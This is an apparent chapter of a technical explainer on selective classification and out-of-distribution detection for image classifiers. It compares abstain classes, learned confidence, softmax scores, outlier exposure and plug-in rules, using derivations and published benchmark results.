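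These results are consistent with the earlier CIFAR-10 results. In 2019, SelectiveNet beat the softmax score of an *ordinary* network, but that comparison didn't include the softmax score of SelectiveNet itself. SelectiveNet could have won because its network was better, even if its refusal output was poor.

The benefit of the special training is harder to judge, because Mishra and colleagues report results for an ordinarily trained network only when it refuses no inputs. On ImageNet-100 its error rate was 21.8%, compared with 21.1% for SelectiveNet and 20.8% for Deep Gamblers, so the special losses seem to have produced slightly better classifiers. A builder needs to train an ordinary network and compare all the scores at the same coverage to find out whether the losses also improve the softmax ranking. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes the mixed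 approach, training a network on SelectiveNet's loss plus an entropy term and ranking inputs by softmax score.

Trying both scores takes little extra work, since these networks all output class probabilities too. A builder can rank the same held-out labelled images by each score and keep the score that works better. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* finds that softmax-based scores are sensitive to the scale of the logits, and proposes two scores that use the raw logits instead.

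### Training the two scores to agree

Mishra and colleagues go a step further and use the softmax score during training. Their SYNC loss adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss that penalises disagreement between the selection output g and the softmax score:

extra term = μ · (g − p_max^γ)²

μ sets the weight of the term, and the power γ changes the value g should match. For the blurred 3, with a p_max of 0.52, that value is 0.72 at γ = 0.5 and 0.19 at γ = 2.5. The term pulls g towards the softmax score and also adjusts the class probabilities towards g.

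This fixed much of the problem with the selection output. On CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage, the error rate fell from SelectiveNet's 10.4% to 4.0%, about the same as the 4.2% from ranking SelectiveNet's predictions by softmax score. On ImageNet-100 at the same coverage, the error rate was 3.3%, lower than with any of the softmax rankings, but at 10% coverage SelectiveNet with the softmax score still had a lower error rate. The changes on Stanford Cars were small.

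But the result depends heavily on γ. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100 at 70% coverage, the selection output had an error rate of 9.3% at γ = 0.5 and 14.0% at γ = 2.5, compared with 12.1% for SelectiveNet. Ranking by softmax score worked best at γ = 2.5, so the builder has to decide which score to use before choosing γ. The loss also only partly removes the cause of the problem, because the softmax score is close to 1 on memorised training images too and so gives g little information about them.

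### What each design needs

All of these methods need some held-out familiar images to set the cut-off, but none needs examples of novel data. Later methods do train an abstain class on outliers. The table lists the other requirements.

| Design | Extra outputs | Retraining for each coverage | Extra data | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep abstaining classifier | Abstain class | No | Held-out images with clean labels, to decide when to stop | Schedule for α |
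| Deep Gamblers | Abstain class | No | Held-out labelled images, to choose o | Payoff o, length of ordinary training |
| SelectiveNet | Selection output, plus a class output used only in training | Yes, for large changes | None; the cut-off images need no labels | Target coverage c |
| ConfidNet | Second network | No | None | Depth, and how long to adjust the copied layers |
| Self-adaptive training | Abstain class, plus a stored target for each training image | No | None | When the targets start to move, and how fast |
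| SYNC | Same as SelectiveNet | Target coverage is still part of the loss | Held-out labelled images, to choose γ | c, μ and γ |

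## What refusal learned from familiar data can tell about unfamiliar data

All the refusal methods described so far learn from familiar data. DeVries and Taylor still expect them to detect unfamiliar data. They reason that people are less confident in unfamiliar situations, so a model with well-calibrated confidence should be able to spot novel inputs. We can examine this argument by asking what a perfectly flexible network would learn from each loss, given unlimited familiar data. Any weakness that remains can't be due to too few examples or poor training.

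### What the hint loss teaches in the limit

The following calculation doesn't come from the papers that introduced the losses, so every step is here to check.

Suppose a network reads only 3s and 8s. Among the familiar images that look exactly like one particular blurred digit, a fraction e are 3s and the rest are 8s, with e at most 0.5. The network's best answer is "8", which is wrong with probability e. Let p be the probability that the network gives to 8.

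With hints on every image, the mixed probability of the right class is 1 − c(1 − p) if the label is 8 and 1 − cp if it is 3. The average loss over these images is

L = −(1 − e) log[1 − c(1 − p)] − e log(1 − cp) − λ log c

It helps to write a = c(1 − p) and b = cp, which add up to c:

L = −(1 − e) log(1 − a) − e log(1 − b) − λ log(a + b)

The loss is convex in this form, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. We assume λ is below 1.

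1. Try p = 1, which makes a = 0 and b = c. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives e / (1 − c) = λ / c, so c = λ / (λ + e).
2. Check whether a smaller p would lower the loss. At a = 0, the slope of L with respect to a is (1 − e) − λ / c, which equals 1 − λ − 2e. It is not negative as long as e is at most (1 − λ) / 2, so p = 1 is best up to that point.
3. For a larger e, set both slopes to zero. This gives 1 − a = (1 − e)c / λ and 1 − b = ec / λ. Adding the two equations gives 2 − c = c / λ, so c = 2λ / (1 + λ).

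With λ = 0.3, the best c stays at 0.46 once e exceeds 0.35, so it is the same for an image with a 36% chance of error as for one with a 50% chance. If λ is 1 or more, the best c is 1 for every e, and the network never uses a hint.

At e = 0.3, the best p is 1 even though 30% of the answers are wrong, because only c reflects the network's uncertainty. Giving hints on only half of the images largely corrects this. If the penalty applies only to the images with hints, the best p at e = 0.3 is about 0.73, close to the true 0.70. The best c changes only a little, to 0.77, 0.52 and 0.48 for e = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

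### The other losses

The earlier formulas give most of the answer for the two losses with an abstain class. In Deep Gamblers, with two classes and a payoff o between 1 and 2, the best strategy bets only on 8 and holds back r = e·o / (o − 1), capped at 1.

The ordinary part of the deep abstaining classifier's loss is lowest when the class probabilities match the true shares of the labels, and it then equals the label entropy H = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e). Substituting H for the ordinary loss in the earlier formula gives r = 1 − α / H if H is above α, and 0 otherwise.

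| Error probability e | Hints: best c, λ = 0.3 | Deep Gamblers: best r, o = 1.5 | Abstaining classifier: best r, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.55 |

All three outputs depend on e and a fixed setting, and on nothing else. The frequency of the image is missing because the full training loss is a weighted sum over all possible images x:

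total loss = Σ P(x) · L(x)

P(x) is the probability of x under the familiar source. A fully flexible network can choose p and c separately for each x, so P(x) multiplies that image's loss without moving its minimum. A clear 8 in ordinary handwriting and a clear 8 in a style that occurs once in a million images both get c = 1. The budget in the hint method doesn't change this, because it adjusts λ for all images at once.

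For the letter K, P(x) is zero, so the term disappears. The training loss is the same whether the network gives K a c of 0.01 or 0.99.

ConfidNet and SelectiveNet have the same limitation. ConfidNet's ideal output, the sum of the squared class probabilities, also depends only on e. SelectiveNet's best selection output accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a cut-off. The mix of familiar data affects where that cut-off falls, but a rare input and a common one with the same expected loss are either both accepted or both rejected.

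An experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues fits this result. They randomised the labels of every monkey in a ten-class training set, and the abstaining classifier then refused about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. The training set contained plenty of monkeys, so the refusals were due to unreliable labels rather than unfamiliar animals.

In this limit, a trained refusal therefore gives no more information about novelty than a calibrated softmax score, which also depends only on the label probabilities. Trained refusal may still work better in practice, because real networks have limited data and share their weights across all inputs.

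### Familiar data alone gives no guarantee

Could a cleverer loss solve the problem using the same data? Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that none can do so for every kind of data. In their setting, the builder chooses the minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a weight w between 0 and 1. The aim is to minimise

(1 − w) · (selective risk on familiar inputs) + w · (share of novel inputs accepted)

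A learning method succeeds if, given enough familiar examples, it has a high probability of coming close to the lowest possible value, whatever the familiar and novel sources are. The theorem shows that no method can succeed if it sees only familiar examples and has at least two different refusal rules to choose from.

The proof shows that a method for this task would also solve an earlier detection problem that researchers had proved unsolvable. To see why, suppose half of the familiar images are clear 1s and half are clear 7s, and the reader must accept at least half of them. In one office, every novel mark is a letter l that looks exactly like a 1, while in another, every novel mark is a symbol that looks exactly like a 7. The best rule accepts only the 7s in the first office and only the 1s in the second, and neither rule lets any novel marks through.

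The training images are the same in both offices, so a learning method has no basis for choosing between the rules. If it accepts only the 7s, it accepts every novel mark in the second office. Any rule that meets the requirement accepts at least half of the novel marks in one of the two offices, and training on additional familiar images doesn't help. Ranking the images instead of setting a cut-off doesn't help either, since scoring 7s above 1s gives an AUROC of 0.75 in the first office and 0.25 in the second.

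The theorem is about guarantees, so a given detector may still work on a given kind of novel data. Its success there has to come from something besides familiar examples, such as a correct assumption about what novel inputs look like.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

The novel marks in the example look identical to digits, but detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and novel inputs never coincide. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper on which the proof by Franc and colleagues relies, shows this for sets of possible rules with limited capacity, such as those that typical networks of a fixed size can represent. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves a stronger version that has no limit on the set of rules and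 holds even if the number of examples needed may differ from one familiar source to another.

A finite training set does not include every familiar image, so a new image that matches none of the training images could be a rare familiar one or a novel one. Infinitely many combinations of sources are consistent with the training data.

Fang and colleagues show that for fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3072 possible 32 × 32 colour images with 256 levels per value, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

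Fang and colleagues also give a more useful condition for cases with a limited number of familiar sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single available rule is close to the best both at answering familiar inputs and at refusing inputs from every novel source under consideration. The letter l violates this condition because the same rule would have to accept familiar 1s and refuse the l, which can look the same. Photographs that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style are more likely to satisfy it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

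Garov and Chaudhuri look for assumptions about the data that are strong enough to separate novel inputs from familiar ones. One is that every novel input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. Their general procedure accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the training data would make it novel. Under this assumption, it accepts any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and it wrongly refuses fewer familiar ones as more training examples cover the familiar data. However, the builder has to know τ and measure distance in a way that actually places novel inputs more than τ from familiar ones.

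It is also sufficient to assume that familiar and novel inputs don't overlap and that the probability distribution of at least one of the two changes smoothly between neighbouring inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

Their procedures use the positions of the training inputs. The refusal losses don't reward using those positions, so the best possible rule combines the estimated error with a separate measure of novelty, the density ratio.

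### Why confidence often falls anyway

Still, networks often become less confident on novel inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output tends to move towards the best constant answer, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network couldn't see the input. For an ordinary classifier, this answer is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it assigns each class a probability of 0.1.

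They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. They measured each shift by how well a small model could be trained to tell the shifted data from the training data. The larger the shift, the closer the outputs came to the best constant answer. The main exceptions they mention are adversarial inputs, which are altered deliberately to mislead the network. They focused on covariate shift, so their results are weaker evidence about new classes.

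Their explanation starts from the weaker response to novel inputs mentioned earlier. The signal from such an input shrinks as it passes through the later layers, so the output comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, the biases nearly reproduce the best constant answer.

This effect can make a network abstain without any novel training data. Kang and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model can't see the image, naming any class has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is best. As they added noise to the images, the model abstained more and more often, while a standard classifier never abstained. This comparison favours the new method because the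 standard classifier had no cut-off on its softmax score. The third method had a cut-off, but Kang and colleagues had calibrated it on the shifted data.

The same idea gives a prediction for the trained refusals. With ten equally common classes, the best constant outputs are:

- **Hints** at λ = 0.3: c = 0.3 / (1.3 × 0.9), or 0.26
- **Deep Gamblers** at o = 2.2: r = 1
- **Deep abstaining classifier** at α = 0.5: r = 1 − 0.5 / log 10, or 0.78

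If networks reached these values, all three methods would refuse very novel inputs. An ordinary classifier with a cut-off on its softmax score would too, because that score would fall to 0.1.

The prediction is less reassuring when one class dominates. If 99% of the patients in the training data are healthy, the best constant answer is "healthy" with a probability of 0.99, and the best constant c is 0.3 / 0.31, or 0.97. An unfamiliar scan would move the network towards a confident "healthy". Predicting rewards would help only if the penalty for missing an ill patient were more than 99 times the reward for a right answer.

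Pearce and colleagues explain why the softmax score in particular tends to fall. If the last layer's features halve in strength and the biases are negligible, every logit halves. This has the same effect as a temperature of 2, which lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.69 in the earlier example. They found that last-layer biases are small in trained networks, so very weak features produce nearly equal logits and a low score.

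Learned confidence lacks this safeguard. If the features vanish, c depends only on the constants in its own branch, so it can be high or low. Kang and colleagues' results suggest a value near 0.26, but they didn't test networks trained with hints. The VGG13 network that accepted 84.1% of one kind of noise may be a case where c stayed high, but the 2018 results don't include the measurements needed to check.

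### High confidence far from the data

However, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost any input, a ReLU network's softmax score approaches 1 as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. ReLU networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

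This happens because such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing logit's lead over the others increases without limit, provided no two classes have identical rates in that region.

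Suppose the logit for 8 is 2k + 1 and the logit for 3 is 1.5k + 4. At k = 1 the network predicts "3" with a score of 0.92. At k = 6 both digits score 0.5, and at k = 30 the network predicts "8" with a score of 0.99999. Confidence can therefore fall as an input moves away from the training data and rise again further out, so the theorem doesn't contradict the pattern Kang and colleagues observed.

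Hein and colleagues point out that adding an abstain class doesn't solve the problem. The class is another logit, and it wins only in directions where it grows fastest. The argument extends to learned confidence if the confidence branch also uses ReLU units. Far out in any direction, the number s that determines c then also changes at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, c approaches 1 or 0, depending on the direction.

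Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much the theorem matters by scaling up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The typical scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range of pixel values. The four networks they tested were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images, so this is worth testing for where sensors are expected to saturate. Training the CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise raised the factor to 45.3 and reduced the share of overconfident answers on the clipped images to 3.4%, but a large enough factor still produced high confidence.

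Their results on ordinary novel images support a weak form of the pattern. The table gives the average softmax score, in percent, for two normally trained networks.

| Training data | Familiar images | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1 | Letters 82.1, clothing 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | House numbers 80.0, CIFAR-100 76.4, smoothed noise 82.5 |

Confidence fell in every case, but it stayed far above the 10% expected if the network had moved completely to the constant answer. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images, the CIFAR-10 network still accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the CIFAR-100 images. Letters, which share many strokes with digits, kept a higher score than clothing.

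### Finding out which effect dominates

A builder can test this on a particular network by changing familiar images in small steps, for example with more noise, rotation or brightness, and recording c, the softmax score and the strength of the last-layer features at each step. If the move towards the constant answer is the stronger effect, c should fall steadily towards its best constant value, which is 0.26 for ten balanced classes at λ = 0.3. If c falls at first and then rises, the effect that Hein and colleagues describe has become stronger. The builder should also record the share of images above the cut-off, because the average can hide a group of very confident answers.

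Repeating the test with several networks trained from different random starts would show whether a fall in c is reliable. The networks may disagree widely where the loss does not constrain the output, as Mukhoti and colleagues found for softmax entropy on images of clothing.

Another test should separate novelty from ambiguity by mixing ambiguous familiar digits with novel marks that strongly resemble one digit. If c depends only on ambiguity, it will be higher for the novel marks than for the ambiguous digits, even if the network does well on a benchmark whose familiar images are nearly all clear.

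The builder also needs to know why the network accepts some novel inputs, and Pearce and colleagues suggest a way to find out. They fit a statistical model to the last-layer features of the training images, with one cluster for each class. A softmax cut-off flags a novel input only if its features lie near a boundary between classes, while the cluster model flags any input whose features lie outside the clusters. If the cluster model flags an input that the softmax cut-off accepts, the features contain evidence of novelty that the softmax score does not reflect. If both accept it, its features overlap with those of the training images.

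Overlap is harder to fix, because c is also computed from these features. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on cars and trucks, which might produce the same features for a dog as for a truck. If it does, both get the same c under any refusal loss. Pearce and colleagues found that overlap caused more of the softmax score's failures on common image tests than extrapolation did. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the overlap.

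## Adding evidence about novelty

A builder who expects both ambiguous and novel inputs needs to estimate two quantities for each input. The first is the chance that the answer would be wrong if the input were familiar, which the refusal methods described so far estimate. The second is the density ratio, found by dividing the input's probability density under the novel source by its density under the familiar one. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) and separate work by Franc and colleagues derived the best way to combine the two.

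### The best rule for mixed inputs

Narasimhan and colleagues assign a penalty to each kind of error. The penalty is c_in for refusing a familiar input, c_out for accepting a novel one, and 1 − c_in − c_out for answering a familiar one wrongly. Correct answers on familiar inputs and refusals of novel ones carry no penalty.

Let P(x) and N(x) be the probabilities of an input x under the familiar and the novel source. Accepting x adds (1 − c_in − c_out) · P(x) · (1 − p_max) + c_out · N(x) to the expected cost, and refusing it adds c_in · P(x). Dividing both by P(x), and writing g for the density ratio N(x) / P(x), gives the rule:

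refuse when (1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − p_max) + c_out · g > c_in

With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the limit is 0.2. The digit reader then treats three inputs as follows:

| Input | p_max | Density ratio | Weighted sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055 | answer |
| Blurred digit | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.03 = 0.255 | refuse as ambiguous |
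| Letter O, read as 0 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.005 + 0.6 = 0.605 | refuse as novel |

A softmax threshold would accept the letter O unless it was set above 0.99, and at that level it would also reject the clear digit.

This rule is equivalent to Chow's rule with a cut-off that rises with the density ratio g. With these costs, the reader refuses when p_max is below 0.6 + 0.6g. The cut-off is 0.66 at a density ratio of 0.1, and above a ratio of 2/3 it exceeds 1, so the reader always refuses.

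The rule applies the penalty c_out to every novel input it accepts, including a typed 9 that the reader would have read correctly. A builder who wants the classifier to cope with covariate shift should therefore count only inputs from new classes as novel. The penalties also have to reflect how common novel inputs are, so c_out should fall if those inputs become rarer.

Franc and colleagues avoid that last problem. As in their impossibility result, the builder chooses a minimum share t of familiar inputs to accept and a weight w for accepted novel ones. The best score is then

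(1 − p_max) + [w · t / (1 − w)] · g

and the classifier refuses the inputs with the highest scores. With w = 0.5 and t = 0.95, the weight on the density ratio is 0.95. The builder finds the cut-off on familiar data alone, by accepting the share t, so it stays valid when the share of novel inputs changes.

Both versions need a true error probability in the first term, so a builder would have to use held-out labelled data to convert learned confidence into that probability. Familiar examples alone aren't enough for the second term, so the builder also needs either an assumption about what novel inputs look like or some data that contains them.

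### A second score from familiar data

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, take the first option. Their method, SIRC, multiplies the doubt in the softmax score by a factor that grows when a second score v is unusually low:

doubt = (1 − softmax score) · [1 + exp(−(v − μ)/σ − 3)]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of v on familiar data. One choice of v is the total strength of the last-layer features. Another is the size of the residual, which is the part of the features outside the main directions of the familiar data. This size is given a minus sign so that a low v indicates novel data.

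For a typical familiar image, v is near μ and the factor is 1.05, so the doubt depends almost entirely on the softmax score. The factor rises to 2 when v is three standard deviations below the mean, and to 21 when it is six below. An image with a softmax score of 0.99 and a v six standard deviations below the mean gets a doubt of 0.21, the same as a typical familiar image with a score of 0.80. If the score rounds to exactly 1, the doubt is zero whatever v is, so the rounding error described earlier is a problem here too.

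Xia and Bouganis trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of novel images, ranging from closely related ImageNet classes to medical images and noise. The table shows the percentage of novel images, and of misclassified images from the 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 accepted when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of its correct answers. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Unlike the softmax score, it always falls when every logit falls. ViM adds energy to the residual.

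| Score | Misread familiar images accepted | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.1 | 43.3 |
| SIRC, softmax and residual | 52.1 | 35.0 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 |
| Residual alone | 96.5 | 79.0 |

Energy detects about as many novel images as SIRC but misses far more of the network's mistakes. A paper that reports only novelty detection would not show this difference. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticizes SIRC's evaluation for still treating the two kinds of failure separately, although Xia and Bouganis also define a joint risk over a mixture of both.

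SIRC's gain varied widely across datasets. It cut false acceptance of noise from 56.8% to 11.0%, but false acceptance of the closely related ImageNet classes stayed at 60%. On colonoscopy frames, the residual was worse than chance. Adding it to the energy score, as ViM does, raised false acceptance there from 14.2% to 44.6%, while combining scores with SIRC raised it only from 26.5% to 27.3%. A bad second score does SIRC little harm because the factor computed from that score never drops below 1.

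Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the best rule is a sum, so SIRC's product can't be optimal in general. Their black-box plug-in rule keeps the sum and uses the reciprocal of a novelty score as the density ratio. They tested it on ImageNet with equal numbers of familiar and novel images, counting an accepted novel image as three times as bad as a mistake on a familiar one. With the residual as the novelty score, the plug-in rule had a lower average risk than SIRC on five of eight novel sets, for example 0.191 against 0.211 on photographs of places. With the feature-strength score, the plug-in rule did worse than the plain softmax score on all eight.

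This is probably because a sum depends on the exact size of the second number, and feature strength isn't a density ratio, even after rescaling. SIRC measures v in standard deviations, so it can work with a score that only roughly tracks novelty. Franc and colleagues also found that SIRC sometimes beat the sum when both used existing novelty scores.

### An abstain class for outliers

The other option is to show the network some novel data. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) return to the abstain class, but now they give it examples by adding 100,000 unlabelled photographs to the training set and labelling them all "abstain". The photographs come from Tiny Images, a large web collection. They use the ordinary loss, with no penalty α to schedule. In use, the network flags an input if the probability of "abstain" exceeds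 a cut-off.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, uses such images without an extra class. It adds a term to the loss for each outlier:

λ · average over the K classes of (−log p_i)

This term is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K, so training pushes the softmax score of outliers to its minimum. The builder has to choose λ. The softmax score is still used to detect novel inputs.

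Thulasidasan and colleagues compared the two on the same type of network. The table gives the percentage of familiar images flagged when the cut-off catches 95% of the novel ones. (This reverses the usual roles, so readers can't compare these figures with false acceptance at 95%.)

| Novel images | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, abstain class | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, abstain class |
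|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.8 | 2.0 | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 12.1 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 9.3 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 17.3 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 23.4 |
| Random noise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 13.3 |

The abstain class looks much better than outlier exposure on scenes, but the figures for outlier exposure come from the paper that introduced it, so other differences in training may explain the gap. Results on text were mixed. In a test of film review classifiers with Wikipedia text as outliers, the abstain class flagged 0.7% of familiar texts and outlier exposure flagged 32.6% when the novel texts were longer film reviews. When the novel texts were descriptions of images, the abstain class flagged 70.9% of familiar texts and outlier exposure flagged 33.0%.

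### Do these methods estimate the same thing?

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each loss teaches a perfectly trained network. Write q for the probability that an input is familiar rather than an outlier. If training uses equal numbers of both, q = 1 / (1 + g), where g is the density ratio for the training outliers. The perfect scores are:

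- one minus the abstain probability: q
- the highest probability of an ordinary class in the same network: q · p_max
- the softmax score after outlier exposure: q · (p_max − 1/K) + 1/K

For the three inputs from the first table, with ten classes, these formulas give:

| Input | One minus abstain | Highest ordinary class | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Blurred digit | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
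| Letter O | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The abstain output doesn't distinguish the blurred digit from the clear one because it measures only novelty. The other two scores respond to both novelty and blur. Training a network to give outliers a low energy score also produces a ranking by q alone.

So the methods estimate the same two quantities but combine them differently. A builder with an abstain class can also recover both quantities and apply the best rule directly. If r is the abstain probability, then g is r / (1 − r) and p_max is the highest ordinary probability divided by 1 − r. For the letter O, where r is 0.667, these formulas give a g of 2 and a p_max of 0.99.

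Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained the methods the same way, on five combinations of familiar data and outliers. Average false acceptance at 95% was 60.8% for an ordinary network, 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for the abstain output and 19.6% for the highest ordinary class. Thulasidasan and colleagues had reported a large advantage for the abstain class, but these results suggest it probably came from the training set-up. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest ordinary class as the safest score when the builder doesn't know what inputs will arrive.

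They also found that the outlier detector worked better when it shared layers with the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained as a separate network accepted 23.5% of novel images, compared with 19.6% for one that shared all but its last layer with the classifier.

### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

A classifier in use collects inputs that nobody has labelled, some familiar and some novel. These come from the source the builder cares about, which a collection of web photographs may not. Franc and colleagues call their method for using them POSCOD, and it works in four steps:

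1. Train the classifier on labelled familiar data as usual.
2. Train a second, binary classifier on the same features to tell familiar examples from the unlabelled mix.
3. Estimate the share π of novel inputs in the mix.
4. Convert the binary classifier's output into a density ratio, and add it to 1 − p_max with the weight given earlier.

Step 4 is necessary because the binary classifier compares familiar data with the mix. Let m be how much more probable an input is in the mix than in the familiar data. Since the mix is partly familiar, m = (1 − π) + π · g, and so

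g = [m − (1 − π)] / π

If 10% of the mix is novel, an input with m = 1.2 has a density ratio g of 3, and one with m = 0.9 has a ratio of 0. Converting m to g multiplies any error in m by 1/π, which is 10 here. Misjudging m by 0.05 therefore changes g by 0.5, which is enough to reverse a decision in the first table.

The formula also implies that m can't be lower than 1 − π, but an ordinary binary classifier can output odds close to zero. POSCOD therefore adds a constant to the odds as a floor, fits it along with the other weights, and calculates π from it. Narasimhan and colleagues' loss-based plug-in trains the class outputs and the binary output together, and estimates the floor from a few inputs known to be familiar. Estimating π also requires that the novel source isn't partly made of familiar data, since no method could then separate the two.

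Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on an ImageNet classifier. Half the images in each unlabelled mix were novel, and the test used other images from the same novel set. The table gives the risk from their objective with w = 0.5, averaged over all values of t, in percent, where lower is better.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
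| SIRC, softmax and residual | 17.5 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| POSCOD ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC, softmax and POSCOD ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Sum, softmax and POSCOD ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The sum roughly halves the risk, although the ratio alone is worse than the softmax score on four of the five sets. This strongly supports using both terms.

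It is weaker evidence against SIRC's formula, because much of SIRC's deficit comes from its default settings. Franc and colleagues also learned the ratio from clean novel examples and tuned both formulas on the test images. SIRC's risk on SSB-hard then fell from 13.2% to 6.6%, close to the tuned sum's 5.9%, and SIRC did slightly better than the sum on NINCO. Nobody can tune on the test images in practice, but a builder with some novel examples could try other settings for SIRC.

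### When the outliers don't match

The main objection to training on outliers is that the detector learns to recognize the outliers it was shown rather than novelty in general. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the abstain class. It abstained on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not reliably on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. *GAFD-CC* (2025) and *BootOOD* (2025) raise the same concern about outlier exposure, and *BootOOD* adds that even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions in novel classes close to the familiar ones.

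Bitterwolf and colleagues' results bear this out. With photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers, the abstain output of a CIFAR-10 network accepted only 2.4% of house numbers but 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images. An ordinary network's softmax score accepted 60.4% of the latter. With Tiny Images as outliers, the abstain output accepted only 24.8% of them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images, so those outliers closely resembled the test images. (The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contains offensive pictures.)

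In the most extreme case, where house numbers were the only training outliers, the classifier abstained on every house number in the test but accepted every image of one kind of noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that using a different resizing method for the outliers can spoil training, because the network learns to detect the resizing.

Narasimhan and colleagues varied the match directly, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The table gives the average risk, and lower is better.

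| Method | Novel data in the unlabelled mix | House numbers | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.344 |
| SIRC, softmax and residual | – | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.311 |
| Black-box plug-in, residual | – | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.264 |
| Loss-based plug-in | same source as the test (10% of the mix) | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.218 |
| Loss-based plug-in | random web images (90%) | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.249 |
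| Loss-based plug-in | OpenImages (90%) | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.292 |

A small amount of matching novel data worked well on all three test sets. With a large amount of mismatched data, results ranged from excellent on the places test set to worse than the softmax score on the house numbers test set.

Training on outliers can also make the classifier worse. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most new classes, though not handwritten digits. But it lowered the network's accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of images, including altered images of the familiar classes.

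Several recent papers answer the objection with better results on data absent from the detector's training. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network to recognise apple leaf diseases, using only 1,600 varied photographs as outliers. With an abstain class, the network accepted at most 0.1% of images of cars, textures and flowers, none of which were among the outliers. Its accuracy on leaves was 94.4%, against 93.4% for the ordinary network. Networks trained with outlier exposure accepted 55%, 28% and 85% of the three sets, and those trained on energy accepted between 21% and 31%.

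Shah's comparison gives the abstain class an advantage, because it was trained on outliers from the start, while the other two methods adjusted a finished classifier. The task is also relatively easy, because all the familiar images show apple leaves and none of the novel ones do. A leaf with an unknown disease would be a harder test, and more like the hamsters that Li and colleagues' network failed on.

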